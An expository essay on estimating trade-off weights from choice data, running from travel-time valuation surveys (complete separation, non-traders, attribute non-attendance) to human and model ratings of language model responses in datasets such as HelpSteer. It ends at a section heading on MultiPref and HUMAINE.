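Travel surveys avoid the problem of undefined objectives because they tell respondents each trip's time in minutes and its price. Governments want to know how much people value an hour of travel time before deciding whether a new road or railway justifies its cost. Real journeys are poor evidence because their time and cost tend to vary together. Economists therefore run stated choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical trips whose times and prices the researcher has set. More than 100,000 people worldwide have taken part in such studies, according to *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* (van de Kaa, 2017).

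The usual analysis relies on the discrete choice model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Each trip has a value equal to a weighted sum of its attributes plus a random term, which stands for everything the researcher can't observe, and people pick the trip with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability of choosing trip i is

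P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ),

where Vᵢ is the weighted sum for trip i and the sum in the denominator covers all the trips on the card. With two trips, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The value of travel time is the weight on an hour divided by the weight on a dollar, so it is a trade-off ratio with units of dollars per hour.

### Three prices for an hour

Suppose a respondent chooses between two trips on each of three cards. The faster trip saves an hour and costs an extra $5 on the first card, $10 on the second and $20 on the third. Someone who pays $5 and $10 but refuses to pay $20 values an hour at between $10 and $20. *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* (Hess, Rose and Polak, 2010) gives the general rule that the value lies between the highest price a person accepts and the lowest price the person refuses. Someone who takes the faster trip on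 all three cards has not refused any price, so we know that an hour is worth more than $20 to this person, but we have no upper limit.

The logit model does not supply the missing upper bound. Let a be the weight on an hour saved and b the weight on a dollar, so that the probability of taking the faster trip at price p is 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − bp))). Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For the person who always takes the faster trip, we can hold b at 0.1 and try larger and larger values of a:

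| Weight on an hour (a) | Implied value of an hour (a/b) | Probability of all three choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30 | 60% |
| 5 | $50 | 93% |
| 10 | $100 | over 99.9% |

Every increase in *a* makes the choices more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. Statisticians call this complete separation, and it happens when some set of weights predicts every choice correctly. Scaling up those weights then always improves the fit. In practice, the software stops at a large weight and reports a very large standard error.

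Complete separation also occurs for the person who refused to pay $20. Weights with a ratio of 15 predict all three of that person's choices, and the probability of those choices rises from 28% when b is 0.1 to 99% when b is 1. The probability can approach 100% only if the ratio is between 10 and 20, so the trade-off ratio stays within those bounds while the noise scale grows without limit. For the person who always takes the faster trip, neither the noise scale nor the ratio has an upper bound.

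Travel time is a dominant attribute for a respondent who always chooses the fastest option, at least on the survey cards shown. Truthfulness is likewise dominant for an annotator who always picks the more truthful response. If the pairs differ by (1, −1) and (1, −2) in truthfulness and helpfulness, those choices show only that a point of truthfulness is worth more than two points of helpfulness to that annotator.

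Analysts usually fit one set of weights to everyone's choices together. This makes the problem easy to miss, because other people's refusals to pay keep the estimate finite. *Investigating the distribution of the value of travel time savings* (Fosgerau, 2006) found that 13% of respondents in a Danish survey were still willing to pay at the highest price on offer, which was €25 an hour according to *Catching the Tail* (Börjesson, Fosgerau and Algers, 2012). The median value of an hour must be below €25, whatever those 13% would have paid, but the mean depends heavily on that amount. If the other 87% value an hour at €6 on average, the overall mean is about €9 when the top group averages €30 and about €44 when it averages €300.

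Background information about respondents can fill the gap. In a working paper of the same title, Fosgerau (2004) could evaluate the mean after adding background variables to the model. Suppose people with twice the income value time twice as highly but are otherwise alike. Offering to save someone on a low income an hour for €25 is then as informative as offering the same saving for €50 to someone with twice the income. This works only if the unexplained differences between people have the same distribution at every income. Börjesson and colleagues call this assumption crucial in their own version of the method.

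### Dropping people who never trade

Many analysts have removed respondents who always choose the fastest or the cheapest option. Hess and colleagues examined how this affects the estimates in four surveys. They call people non-traders if they choose the same option every time, such as always the car or always the trip on the left. Lexicographic respondents judge by only some of the attributes, for example by always taking the cheapest trip. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Inconsistent respondents give answers that seem to contradict each other, such as agreeing to pay a high price to save an hour on one card and refusing a lower price on another.

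| Survey | What people chose between | Always the same option | Always best on one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2,197 people | Two routes differing in time and cost | 1% | 16% cheapest, 6% fastest |
| South Yorkshire, 296 people | Their current car or bus trip and a new tram | 35% | 25% cheapest, 14% shortest wait or parking search |
| Australia, first survey, 466 people | A recent trip and two alternatives | 5% | 16% lowest toll |
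| Australia, second survey, 573 people | A recent trip and two alternatives | 19% | 44% lowest toll |

The figures in the last column are easiest to interpret for Denmark, where the trips had only two attributes. In the other surveys, two options could have the same toll or fare, so a person who always chose the lowest might still have traded off other attributes when the options tied.

The Danish estimates changed a great deal depending on who was in the sample:

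| Respondents in the sample | Number | Value of an hour (Danish kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,197 | 37.9 |
| All except those who always chose the cheapest | 1,848 | 56.1 |
| All except those who always chose the fastest | 2,072 | 28.3 |
| All except both of these groups | 1,723 | 44.2 |
| Only people with inconsistent answers | 1,178 | 48.0 |
| Only people who traded and were consistent | 545 | 37.2 |

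The last estimate is close to the first, but Hess and colleagues call this a coincidence. Over half the sample gave inconsistent answers, even though each card compared only two trips on two attributes. In South Yorkshire, removing people who always chose the cheapest option raised the estimated value of an hour in the car for car users from £4.82 to £9.27. The second figure has a standard error of more than £6, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

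For the Danish data, Hess and colleagues lean towards removing the awkward respondents, partly because the model then fits better. Their measure of fit, on which 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, rises from 0.04 with everyone included to 0.21 with only the 545 consistent traders. This is weak evidence, because almost any model will fit better once the analyst deletes the answers it predicts badly. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that, in a model with random errors, some people who weigh time against money will also look inconsistent by chance. They also warn that aggressive cleaning selects people by the preferences the survey is supposed to measure. Removing people who always choose the cheapest trip removes many of those who value time least, so the average value of time has to rise.

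### Why someone might never trade

A respondent who always chooses the faster trip may be unwilling to give up time for any amount of money, a preference that no finite trade-off ratio can describe. Or the respondent may have an ordinary trade-off but value time too highly for the survey to measure. For example, they might switch to the slower trip to save $40, but no question offers a saving that large. Tired or bored respondents may look only at the travel times to finish sooner. On a contested subject such as road tolls, some respondents may choose answers as a protest.

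If people ignore cost just to simplify the task, their answers make time look more valuable than it is to them, but if they always chose the fastest trip because the prices were too low to make them accept a slower one, the estimated value of time will probably be too low. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, tried to tell these cases apart by comparing people's choices with what they said about the attributes. They used three Norwegian internet surveys in which each respondent saw several blocks of six or nine cards. Between 21% and 41% of respondents, depending on the survey and block, always chose the trip that was best on the same attribute. Drivers in a survey about traffic information mostly did this for travel time, while public transport passengers in Oslo mostly did it for price.

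Before making their choices, respondents rated how important the difference between the best and worst levels of each attribute was to them. In the traffic survey, 77% of people whose choices were all decided by one attribute had rated that attribute "very important", the top rating. Among people who traded, 42% gave that rating. For bus passengers in the town of Tønsberg, the figures were 72% and 39%. These ratings are useful evidence because people gave them before choosing, so they couldn't have invented them to justify their choices. But people who focused on their favourite attribute to save effort could also have given these ratings, so they don't rule out simplification.

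After the third block, Killi and colleagues asked respondents how many attributes had decided their choices. In the traffic survey, 36% of the one-attribute choosers said just one, compared with 12% of those who traded attributes off. In Oslo the figures were 10% and 6.5%. Most people whose choices looked lexicographic therefore said they had weighed several attributes. Among those who named just one, between 55% and 86% explained that the others mattered little to them, and only a small fraction said they had wanted to make the task easier. People may not know or admit why they chose as they did, so these answers are weaker evidence than the earlier ratings.

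Killi and colleagues found no increase in one-attribute choices towards the end of a survey, although tiredness should produce one. In Oslo, the share always choosing the lowest price fell from 24% in the first block to 14% in the next two. This comparison is rough because the attributes changed between blocks, but the fall could mean that some people used price as a shortcut until they understood the task. Richer people were more likely to choose the fastest trip every time, and poorer public transport passengers were more likely to choose the cheapest, which fits the idea of a steep trade-off between time and money.

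The ranges on the cards were also narrow, with most levels 25% above or below those of the respondent's own trip. For a 30-minute trip that costs €2, the largest difference in cost is €1 and the smallest non-zero difference in time is 7.5 minutes. Leaving the third attribute aside, such a respondent would never have to pay more than €8 to save an hour. Killi and colleagues conclude that narrow ranges combined with steep trade-offs were the main cause, though they can't rule out simplification.

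### Raising the price

Killi and colleagues suggest two experiments that would separate the explanations better. Researchers could randomly give some respondents a wider range of prices, and could randomly give some a simpler task. The predictions for someone who always took the faster trip in the original survey are:

| Explanation | With higher prices for an hour | With a simpler task |
|---|---|---|
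| Refusal to trade at any price | Still always takes the faster trip | Still always takes the faster trip |
| Trade-off steeper than the range allows | Takes the slower trip when the price is high enough | Still always takes the faster trip |
| Simplification | Hard to predict, because larger differences attract more attention | Takes the slower trip on some cards, if the original range was wide enough |

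Börjesson and colleagues ran something close to the first experiment. Their Swedish survey copied most of the Danish design but raised the top price from €25 to €50 an hour. After they removed people who always ticked the left or right option, among others, only about 1% of the 1,317 drivers still chose the faster option on every card or the cheaper option on every card. Between 87% and 93% of the estimated values were below €25, roughly in line with the Danish data. Most of the missing Danish values therefore probably lay between €25 and €50, and Börjesson and colleagues argue that discarding those respondents would have been a mistake.

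This is strong evidence against a widespread refusal to trade, although it compares two countries instead of random halves of one sample. It is less informative about simplification. Hensher (2012), in *Attribute Processing as a Behavioural Strategy in Choice Making*, reviews an experiment with 16 survey designs in which people reported ignoring more attributes when the differences between levels were small. A wider price range could therefore make people start considering the price, as well as giving them a price high enough to refuse.

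Van de Kaa tested for true lexicographic choice without changing the cards. In two Dutch surveys with 7,147 usable respondents, 9% always chose the faster trip and 2% always chose the cheaper one. People who truly ignore cost should be equally common at every income, but the share who always chose the faster trip rose with income, and the fitted trend fell to zero at zero income. The surveys, held in 1988 and 1997, used the same prices in guilders, so inflation made saving an hour about 20% cheaper in real terms in the later one. More people always chose the faster trip in 1997 and fewer always chose the cheaper one, as ordinary trade-offs would predict.

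The income test has a weakness because the habit of always taking the fastest option without looking at prices might itself become more common with income. The comparison between the two years helps here, since a person with that habit wouldn't respond to a 20% fall in real prices.

The Dutch data also suggest that many apparently inconsistent people were weighing time against money. Each person chose between two options on each of 12 cards, which allows 4,096 patterns of answers. Fixed weights on time and money can produce only 13 of these patterns, and 31% of respondents gave one of them. Van de Kaa then allowed for loss aversion, where a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size.

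Suppose a person refuses to pay 1.50 guilders to save ten minutes, and also refuses a five-minute delay that would save 1 guilder. With fixed weights, the first refusal implies that an hour is worth less than 9 guilders to them, and the second implies that it is worth more than 12, so the two conflict. Both refusals are consistent if an hour is worth 10.80 guilders and losses count 1.5 times as much as gains. Paying 1.50 guilders then counts as a loss of 2.25, which outweighs a time saving worth 1.80, and the five-minute delay counts as a loss of 1.35, which outweighs the guilder saved.

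If losses count up to 2.5 times as much as gains, weighted sums can produce 29 patterns, which cover 67% of respondents. Other variants, such as values that don't rise in a straight line, bring the total to 78%. Flexibility alone probably doesn't account for most of the rise from 31% to 67%, because 29 patterns are still less than 1% of those possible. Some rules of thumb produce the same patterns, however, so fewer than 78% of respondents may have actually used weighted sums. Van de Kaa found that rules such as rejecting every trip above some limit on time or cost added very little to what weighted sums already explained.

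Loss aversion affects any weight recovered from these surveys, and a single ratio of weights does not show its effect. In the Swedish data, people's value of time was about 38% lower when they were asked to pay for a faster trip than when they were offered money for a slower one.

Protest votes require a different correction. In the Australian surveys, Hess and colleagues added a fixed penalty for any trip with a toll, to separate dislike of paying any toll from sensitivity to its size. In the second survey, this raised the value that commuters put on an hour of free-flowing traffic, measured against tolls, from 9.57 to 16.90 Australian dollars. In the first survey, it lowered the corresponding value from 17.39 to 15.31 dollars, so the penalty does not always have the effect expected from correcting for protest votes.

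### Ignoring an attribute or caring little about it

A person who always chooses the fastest trip may have ignored the price. Researchers call this attribute non-attendance, and they identify it by asking people which attributes they ignored or by inferring it from their choices. With either method, it is hard to distinguish a weight of zero from a small one.

The common way to infer that people ignore an attribute is a latent class model, which assumes hidden groups of people. For each attribute, one group has a weight of exactly zero, and the analyst estimates the other group's weight and the size of each group. The model has no separate group for people with small weights, so it can class them as ignoring the attribute. If half of the respondents have a weight of 1 on fare and the other half have a weight of 0.1, the second half will fit the zero group better than a group with a weight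 near 1, and the estimated share of people who ignore fare will be about half.

*It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) shows how large this error can be. In a survey of 368 British rail and bus commuters who each made ten choices, the standard model put 44% in the group that ignores fare. When the researchers estimated both groups' weights on fare instead of fixing one at zero, the model fitted much better, and the smaller weight was clearly different from zero. They then let the non-zero weights vary continuously from person to person, and the estimated share ignoring fare fell to zero. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, the same change reduced that share from 39% to 16%, but the share ignoring free wifi only fell from 94% to 80%.

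These lower shares also depend on the assumption that the non-zero weights follow a lognormal distribution. That distribution can place many people close to zero, so some who truly ignore an attribute can be counted as giving it a small weight. The choice of model also greatly affects the trade-off ratio. For the first survey, the average value of an hour was 46 pence under the standard model and £6.09 under the more flexible one. The 46 pence figure leaves out people classed as ignoring fare, because a weight of zero on money makes the value of an hour infinite.

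Asking people which attributes they ignored doesn't solve the problem. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, asked 916 rail travellers whether they had ignored seat reservations, wifi or ticket flexibility. Those who said they had ignored wifi still chose as if it were worth £1.00 to them, compared with £5.02 for the others. For a reserved seat, the figures were £1.11 and £5.67. Most people who said they had ignored an attribute probably gave it little weight, but a mixture of people who gave it none and people who gave it some would produce similar averages. The estimated value of travel time was about £8.70 an hour whether or not the model allowed for the two groups, so at least in this survey the problem did not affect the main trade-off, between time and money.

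A person can also ignore an attribute in a survey but care about it elsewhere. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2007), in *Incorporating discontinuous preferences into the analysis of discrete choice experiments*, point out that respondents who ignored cost in an Irish survey on protecting rural landscapes would still almost certainly prefer to pay less. Likewise, a weight of zero on harmlessness could mean that annotators don't care about harm, that they didn't check for it, or that no response in the data was harmful enough to matter.

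### Comparing weights between groups

Raw weights can't show whether one group cares more about an attribute than another group does, because they also reflect each group's noise scale. Three groups of travellers could respond to offers of an hour saved as follows:

| Group | Weight on an hour | Weight on a dollar | Value of an hour | Share paying $10 | Share paying $20 | Share paying $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
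| A | 4 | 0.2 | $20 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | $20 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | $30 | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Groups A and B differ only in their noise scales. Group C puts a smaller weight on an hour of travel time than group A does, but is willing to pay more to save an hour.

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this in 1993. The analyst first fits separate weights to each group, then fits one set of weights to both groups together, with all of group B's attribute differences multiplied by a number s. The analyst tries many values of s and keeps the one that fits best. If the combined model fits almost as well as the separate ones, the groups could share weights and differ only in noise, and s estimates the ratio of their noise scales. For groups A and B, s would be 0.5. With K attributes, the separate models have 2K weights and the combined model has K weights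 plus s, so a likelihood-ratio test has K − 1 degrees of freedom. With two attributes, it tests whether the single trade-off ratio is the same in both groups.

If the test rejects shared weights, as it should for A and C given enough data, the analyst can't say which group is noisier without a further assumption, such as that a dollar matters equally to both groups. Group C's weight on an hour is 0.75 times group A's and its weight on a dollar is 0.5 times, so no single ratio of noise scales can account for both differences.

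Campbell and colleagues use the same idea to compare people who considered every attribute with people who said they had ignored some. They fix the first group's noise scale at 1 and estimate the second group's scale together with the weights, instead of searching over trial values. They also set an attribute's weight to zero for anyone who reported ignoring it. The comparison of noise scales therefore assumes that both groups put the same weights on the attributes they considered, and that people correctly reported what they had ignored. The rail travellers who said they had ignored wifi give some reason to doubt the second assumption.

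Analysts can cancel out the noise scale by comparing trade-off ratios, but this doesn't help when one attribute decides every choice. If everyone in one group takes the faster trip on every card, their choices put only a lower bound on that group's ratio and give no finite estimate of s.

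## Rated model answers: attributes that hardly vary or vary together

Travel researchers choose the times and prices on their cards, but researchers who collect ratings of language models' answers have to work with whatever differences the models produce, and the models hardly differ on some attributes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran into this problem when they tried to find out what a single quality score captures. The problem remains, although the models they tested are now obsolete.

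Hosking and colleagues had four models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Adding reference texts brought the total to 900 responses. One group of crowdworkers checked each response for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, refusals of reasonable requests and harmful content. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how many points each type of error took off the overall score. Six of the ten types received a weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt had much smaller ones. Harmfulness and poor fluency received no weight.

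These zeros don't show that annotators are indifferent to harmful or ungrammatical answers. Hosking and colleagues expected both to matter, and attributed the zeros to how rare such answers were. Crowdworkers marked only about 0.3% of the responses (three out of 900) as harmful and about 1% as poorly written.

The method they used, Lasso regression, is especially hard on rare errors. It looks for weights that predict the overall scores well, but charges a penalty for every weight in proportion to its size. Suppose an error occurs in a share p of responses, independently of other errors, and takes b points off the score. In the usual form of the method, with a penalty of α, the estimated weight is

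max(0, b − α / (p(1 − p))).

Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01. For harmfulness, p is about 0.0033, so the method subtracts about 3 points from the true effect. Harmfulness would therefore receive weight only if it lowered a response's score by more than 3 points, on a scale that spans only 4 points. The method subtracts about 0.9 points for fluency, 0.5 for refusal and 0.2 for factual errors, so refusal came first even though the penalty reduced its effect more than that of factual errors.

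### How much data a weight needs

A regression without a penalty would give harmfulness some weight, but a very imprecise one. The variance of an estimated weight is

Var(ŵⱼ) = σ² / (n · Var(xⱼ) · (1 − Rⱼ²)),

where n is the number of observations, σ² is the variance of the noise, Var(xⱼ) is the variance of attribute j, and Rⱼ² is the share of that variance that the other attributes can predict. When the data are choices between two responses, xⱼ is the difference within a pair. For the Bradley-Terry model, the formula is then approximately right with σ² = 4, provided most choices are close to even.

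Suppose responses differ by one point on an attribute in half of all pairs, and each response is equally likely to score higher. Var(x) is then 0.5. If they differ in only 2% of pairs, Var(x) is 0.02, so the analyst needs 25 times as many pairs for the same precision. With 1,000 pairs and no correlation between attributes, the standard error is about 0.09 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The analyst could reliably distinguish a true weight of 0.5 from zero only in the first case.

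More data can solve this problem as long as the attribute sometimes differs between responses. If it never does, Var(x) is zero and the rank condition fails. A ceiling effect brings a dataset closer to this case.

The term 1 − R² reflects the effect of collinearity. If two attributes correlate at 0.85, each explains 72% of the other's variance, and the variance of each estimated weight is 3.6 times what it would be without the correlation. An analyst can still estimate the sum of the two weights quite well from the choices. If both attributes have the same spread, the estimated difference between their weights has about 12 times the variance of the estimated sum, since (1 + 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) is 12.3. The analyst might therefore estimate accurately that raising both attributes by one point is worth 3, but have little evidence about whether the weights are (2, 1) or (1, 2).

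### What changed between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

NVIDIA has released a series of datasets in which people rate several attributes of each response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected 37,120 responses from a single 43-billion-parameter model. One annotator scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used stronger and more varied models, and had at least three people rate each of 21,362 responses. Each cell below gives the HelpSteer figure and then the HelpSteer2 figure:

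| Attribute | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness | Rise in helpfulness per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.84, 2.96 | 0.99, 1.27 | 0.85, 0.94 | 0.84, 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30, 3.64 | 0.77, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.81, 0.97 |
| Complexity | 1.44, 1.70 | 0.82, 0.70 | 0.24, 0.18 | 0.28, 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 1.53, 2.00 | 0.93, 0.76 | 0.26, 0.06 | 0.27, 0.10 |

The last column is calculated from the published figures by multiplying the correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness (0.98 in HelpSteer and 1.27 in HelpSteer2) and dividing by the attribute's standard deviation.

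In the HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues regressed helpfulness on the other four attributes. Together these explained 73.0% of its variance, and each made a statistically significant contribution. But correctness alone explains 0.8525², or 72.7%, so the other three added only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence alone would explain 40%. These figures imply a correlation between about 0.7 and 0.8 between annotators' scores for coherence and correctness. The 37,000 ratings are enough for a precise estimate despite this collinearity, but most of coherence's apparent connection with helpfulness disappears once the regression includes correctness.

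Helpfulness is the outcome in this regression, so its correlation of 0.85 with correctness does not inflate the variance of the estimated weights. It would if a regression explained overall preferences by separate weights on helpfulness and correctness. The correlation would then multiply the variance by 3.6 in HelpSteer and by 9 in HelpSteer2, where it is 0.94, assuming that differences within pairs correlate as strongly as scores across all responses.

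Such an analysis would also have a conceptual problem, because helpfulness in these datasets is close to an overall rating of the response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) adds direct comparisons of the same response pairs, and the strength of preference correlates at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Weighing helpfulness against correctness would therefore largely mean weighing an overall rating against one of its own components.

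In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a better predictor because nearly all the responses were now coherent. They also infer from the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity that these attributes influenced annotators less. The last column of the table supports this only for verbosity. Each additional point of complexity was associated with a slightly larger rise in helpfulness than before, and each additional point of coherence with a rise of 0.97 points, up from 0.81. The correlation for coherence still fell because coherence scores varied less and helpfulness scores varied more. These figures aren't weights, since they don't hold the other attributes fixed, but they show how a correlation can fall even when the slope rises.

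To rank new responses, the HelpSteer2 paper combines predicted scores as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, a test for reward models, so they are not estimates of the annotators' own weights. Very different weights would rank most responses the same way. On HelpSteer2's human ratings, if we leave coherence aside and move all of correctness's weight to helpfulness, the new scores correlate at about 0.98 with the old ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored slightly higher on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes (93.0% versus 92.4%).

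### Whether stronger models worsen ceilings

The variance of coherence scores was 29% lower in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. All else equal, an analyst would need about 40% more ratings to estimate coherence's weight as precisely. Much of the remaining variation may also be noise. HelpSteer2's annotators agreed less on coherence (0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on correctness (0.79), even after Wang and colleagues had discarded outlying annotations.

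Stronger models may explain the higher coherence scores, but the prompts, the annotators and the number of ratings per response also changed. Correctness, by contrast, rose a little on average while its variance rose by more than 60%, perhaps because HelpSteer2 drew on many models of different strengths. Better models can leave one attribute with almost no variation while another still varies widely.

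Later evidence from different settings also supports the idea that scores vary less when the text is better. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) used language models to score translations and summaries. Every judge gave reference texts higher and less varied scores than it gave real systems' output. The judges could therefore distinguish good from bad when quality varied, and the narrow range of their scores for the references reflected the texts. However, reference texts aren't the same as output from newer models.

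*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied open-ended questions, for which quite different answers often get similar average ratings from people. Reward models and language-model judges matched human scores less well on these closely rated answers. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations tend to fall when scores vary less. Still, more of the comparisons between strong models will probably involve closely rated answers, and annotators' choices will then depend on finer differences than a five-point scale can record.

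None of these comparisons keeps the prompts and raters the same while the models improve. The evidence is good enough to expect ceilings on basic attributes such as fluency and coherence, but it doesn't show that every objective is approaching one. Before fitting any weights, an auditor can check a dataset by counting how many of its pairs differ on each attribute.

### Halo effects

Ratings of two attributes can rise and fall together because good responses tend to be good in several ways, or because annotators form one impression that influences every score. The second is a halo effect, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true differences in ability explain. Correlated ratings alone therefore do not prove a halo effect.

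Hosking and colleagues showed annotators a model's response to a prompt beside a response the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced response lower on relevance, as they should, and lower overall in more than 97% of cases, so they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses, even though moving a response to another prompt can't make a true statement false or make the response contradict itself. They did this despite instructions that a correct but irrelevant answer should still pass on factuality.

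A halo effect can produce a positive estimated weight for an attribute whose true weight is zero. Suppose the overall score depends only on relevance, so factual accuracy has a true weight of zero. The overall score and true accuracy vary independently, each with a variance of 1. If the halo effect makes the accuracy rating equal to true accuracy plus half the overall score, regressing the overall score on this rating alone gives a weight of 0.5 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.4. Collecting more ratings would make this estimate more precise but no closer to zero.

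In their main analysis, Hosking and colleagues had different people mark errors and give overall scores, which limits how much one judgment can influence the other. They also asked the people who marked errors for an overall score. For almost every type of error, these scores correlated more strongly with the error marks than the separate group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming: checking for certain errors made people think about them when they judged quality. A halo effect could also have contributed. HelpSteer's annotators each gave all five scores, so the correlation of 0.85 between correctness and helpfulness is probably due partly to priming and a halo effect.

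*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that outside readers' ratings of conversations about films varied together, as a single signal of overall quality. The paper calls this a pronounced halo effect, but its evidence is a correlation matrix, which would look much the same if some conversations really were better in every respect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) provides a cleaner test, with a language model as the annotator. Adding a sentence saying a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points, although the endorsement had no bearing on the business model's quality.

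Sunkavalli tried to separate halo effects from real quality in essay scores given by language models, by examining what remained of the scores after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and judge severity. Scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the remaining correlation between dimensions. The test was exploratory and used essays, but separate calls would be easy to try when rating responses. An early comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained human raters, but a check that used the same scoring scheme for both found no credible evidence that the models showed more.

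### Confident wording hides factual errors

Factual errors had a low weight in Hosking and colleagues' regression even though they were more common than refusals. Rarity can't explain this, but a second experiment suggests that annotators may have missed many of the errors. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, then had crowdworkers check the responses for errors. They also checked about 60 responses of each kind themselves. After they excluded refusals, the shares with a factual error were:

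| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers' figure | Researchers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously and with uncertainty | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively and persuasively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses were the most accurate according to the crowdworkers' figures and the least accurate according to the researchers'. The researchers' samples are small, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap of 22 percentage points between the two groups' figures for assertive responses is too large to dismiss. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

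Missed errors can make a large weight look small. Suppose 20 responses out of 100 contain a factual error, and people would take two points off any response they knew to be wrong. The people marking errors and the people giving overall scores each notice one error in five, independently of each other. This is roughly the crowdworkers' rate without an instruction about tone. The four responses marked as wrong then lose 0.4 points on average, and the other 96 lose about 0.07, because 16 of them are also wrong. The regression would estimate that a factual error lowers the score by about 0.33 points instead of 2.

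Tone can also bias the weight on accuracy upwards. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, and crowdworkers marked fewer factual errors in assertive responses. If a regression leaves out assertiveness, the weight on apparent accuracy will include some of assertiveness's appeal. Including assertiveness would reduce this bias but wouldn't recover the errors that annotators missed. Finding those requires someone to check the facts independently of the annotators.

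### Reading weights from what annotators mention

Annotators often explain their choices, and *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) proposes learning an objective's weight from how often people report it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports frequencies of this kind. Its annotators compared 40,476 pairs of responses and justified each preference in a sentence or two. Words linked to correctness appeared in 49.4% of the justifications, those linked to coherence in 49.5%, and those linked to verbosity in 31.2%.

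If these counts were used as weights, verbosity would be more than 60% as important as correctness. Yet under the guidelines, verbosity should usually have had no direct effect on annotators' preferences unless the responses tied on everything else. Annotators may have ignored the guidelines, or the keyword list may have counted praise for completeness as comments about verbosity. The list includes "detailed", "comprehensive" and "thorough" as verbosity words, but an annotator might use any of them to praise a complete answer, and the guidelines treat completeness as part of correctness. The count also combines "concise" with "verbose", so it can't show whether annotators wanted longer or shorter responses.

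The counts also depend on how much people write and who does the counting. In HelpSteer3's multilingual part, where justifications averaged 144 characters against 215 overall, every attribute came up less often. HelpSteer2-Preference had much longer justifications, and its two papers give three different counts for them:

| Attribute | Keywords, 2024 paper | Language model's classification, 2024 paper | Keywords, 2025 paper |
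|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% |

The 2024 keyword count covers one justification per pair, so the samples may differ slightly. If mentions measured weights, correctness would weigh 3.7 times as much as coherence by the first method, twice as much by the second, and about as much by the third.

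In the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues were surprised that verbosity came up more often than coherence in their keyword count. They suggest that most of the responses were already near the top of the coherence scale. The language model's classification puts coherence ahead of verbosity, so the keywords may partly explain the result. But better counting wouldn't solve the problem they describe, because an annotator comparing two perfectly coherent responses has no reason to mention coherence, however much that person would mind an incoherent one.

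Xiong and Singh's formal model is more careful than the idea of counting mentions. It assumes that an annotator names objective i with a probability proportional to

exp(αᵢ · |gap on objective i|),

where αᵢ is the weight. Suppose coherence has a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4. If two responses differ by one point on each, the annotator names coherence 55% of the time. If they differ by 0.1 points on coherence and 2 points on correctness, the figure falls to 32%, although the weights haven't changed. An analyst who knows the gaps can allow for this. But when the gap on an objective is zero, the exponent is zero whatever the weight, so the mention provides no direct evidence about that weight.

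Xiong and Singh's guarantees don't cover this case because they require responses from the best possible model and the starting model to differ, on average, by at least some positive amount γ on every objective. The error bound grows in proportion to 1/γ. The experiments used weights set in advance, so they don't test how well the method would recover weights from real annotators.

HelpSteer2's pairs have both attribute ratings and written justifications, so an analyst could take only the pairs that differ by one point on coherence, count how often annotators mention it, and then do the same for correctness. This would keep an attribute from looking important just because responses often differ on it. The count would still cover only the reasons annotators write down, which may not be the ones that decided their choices.

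## MultiPref and HUMAINE: how few comparisons test a trade-off

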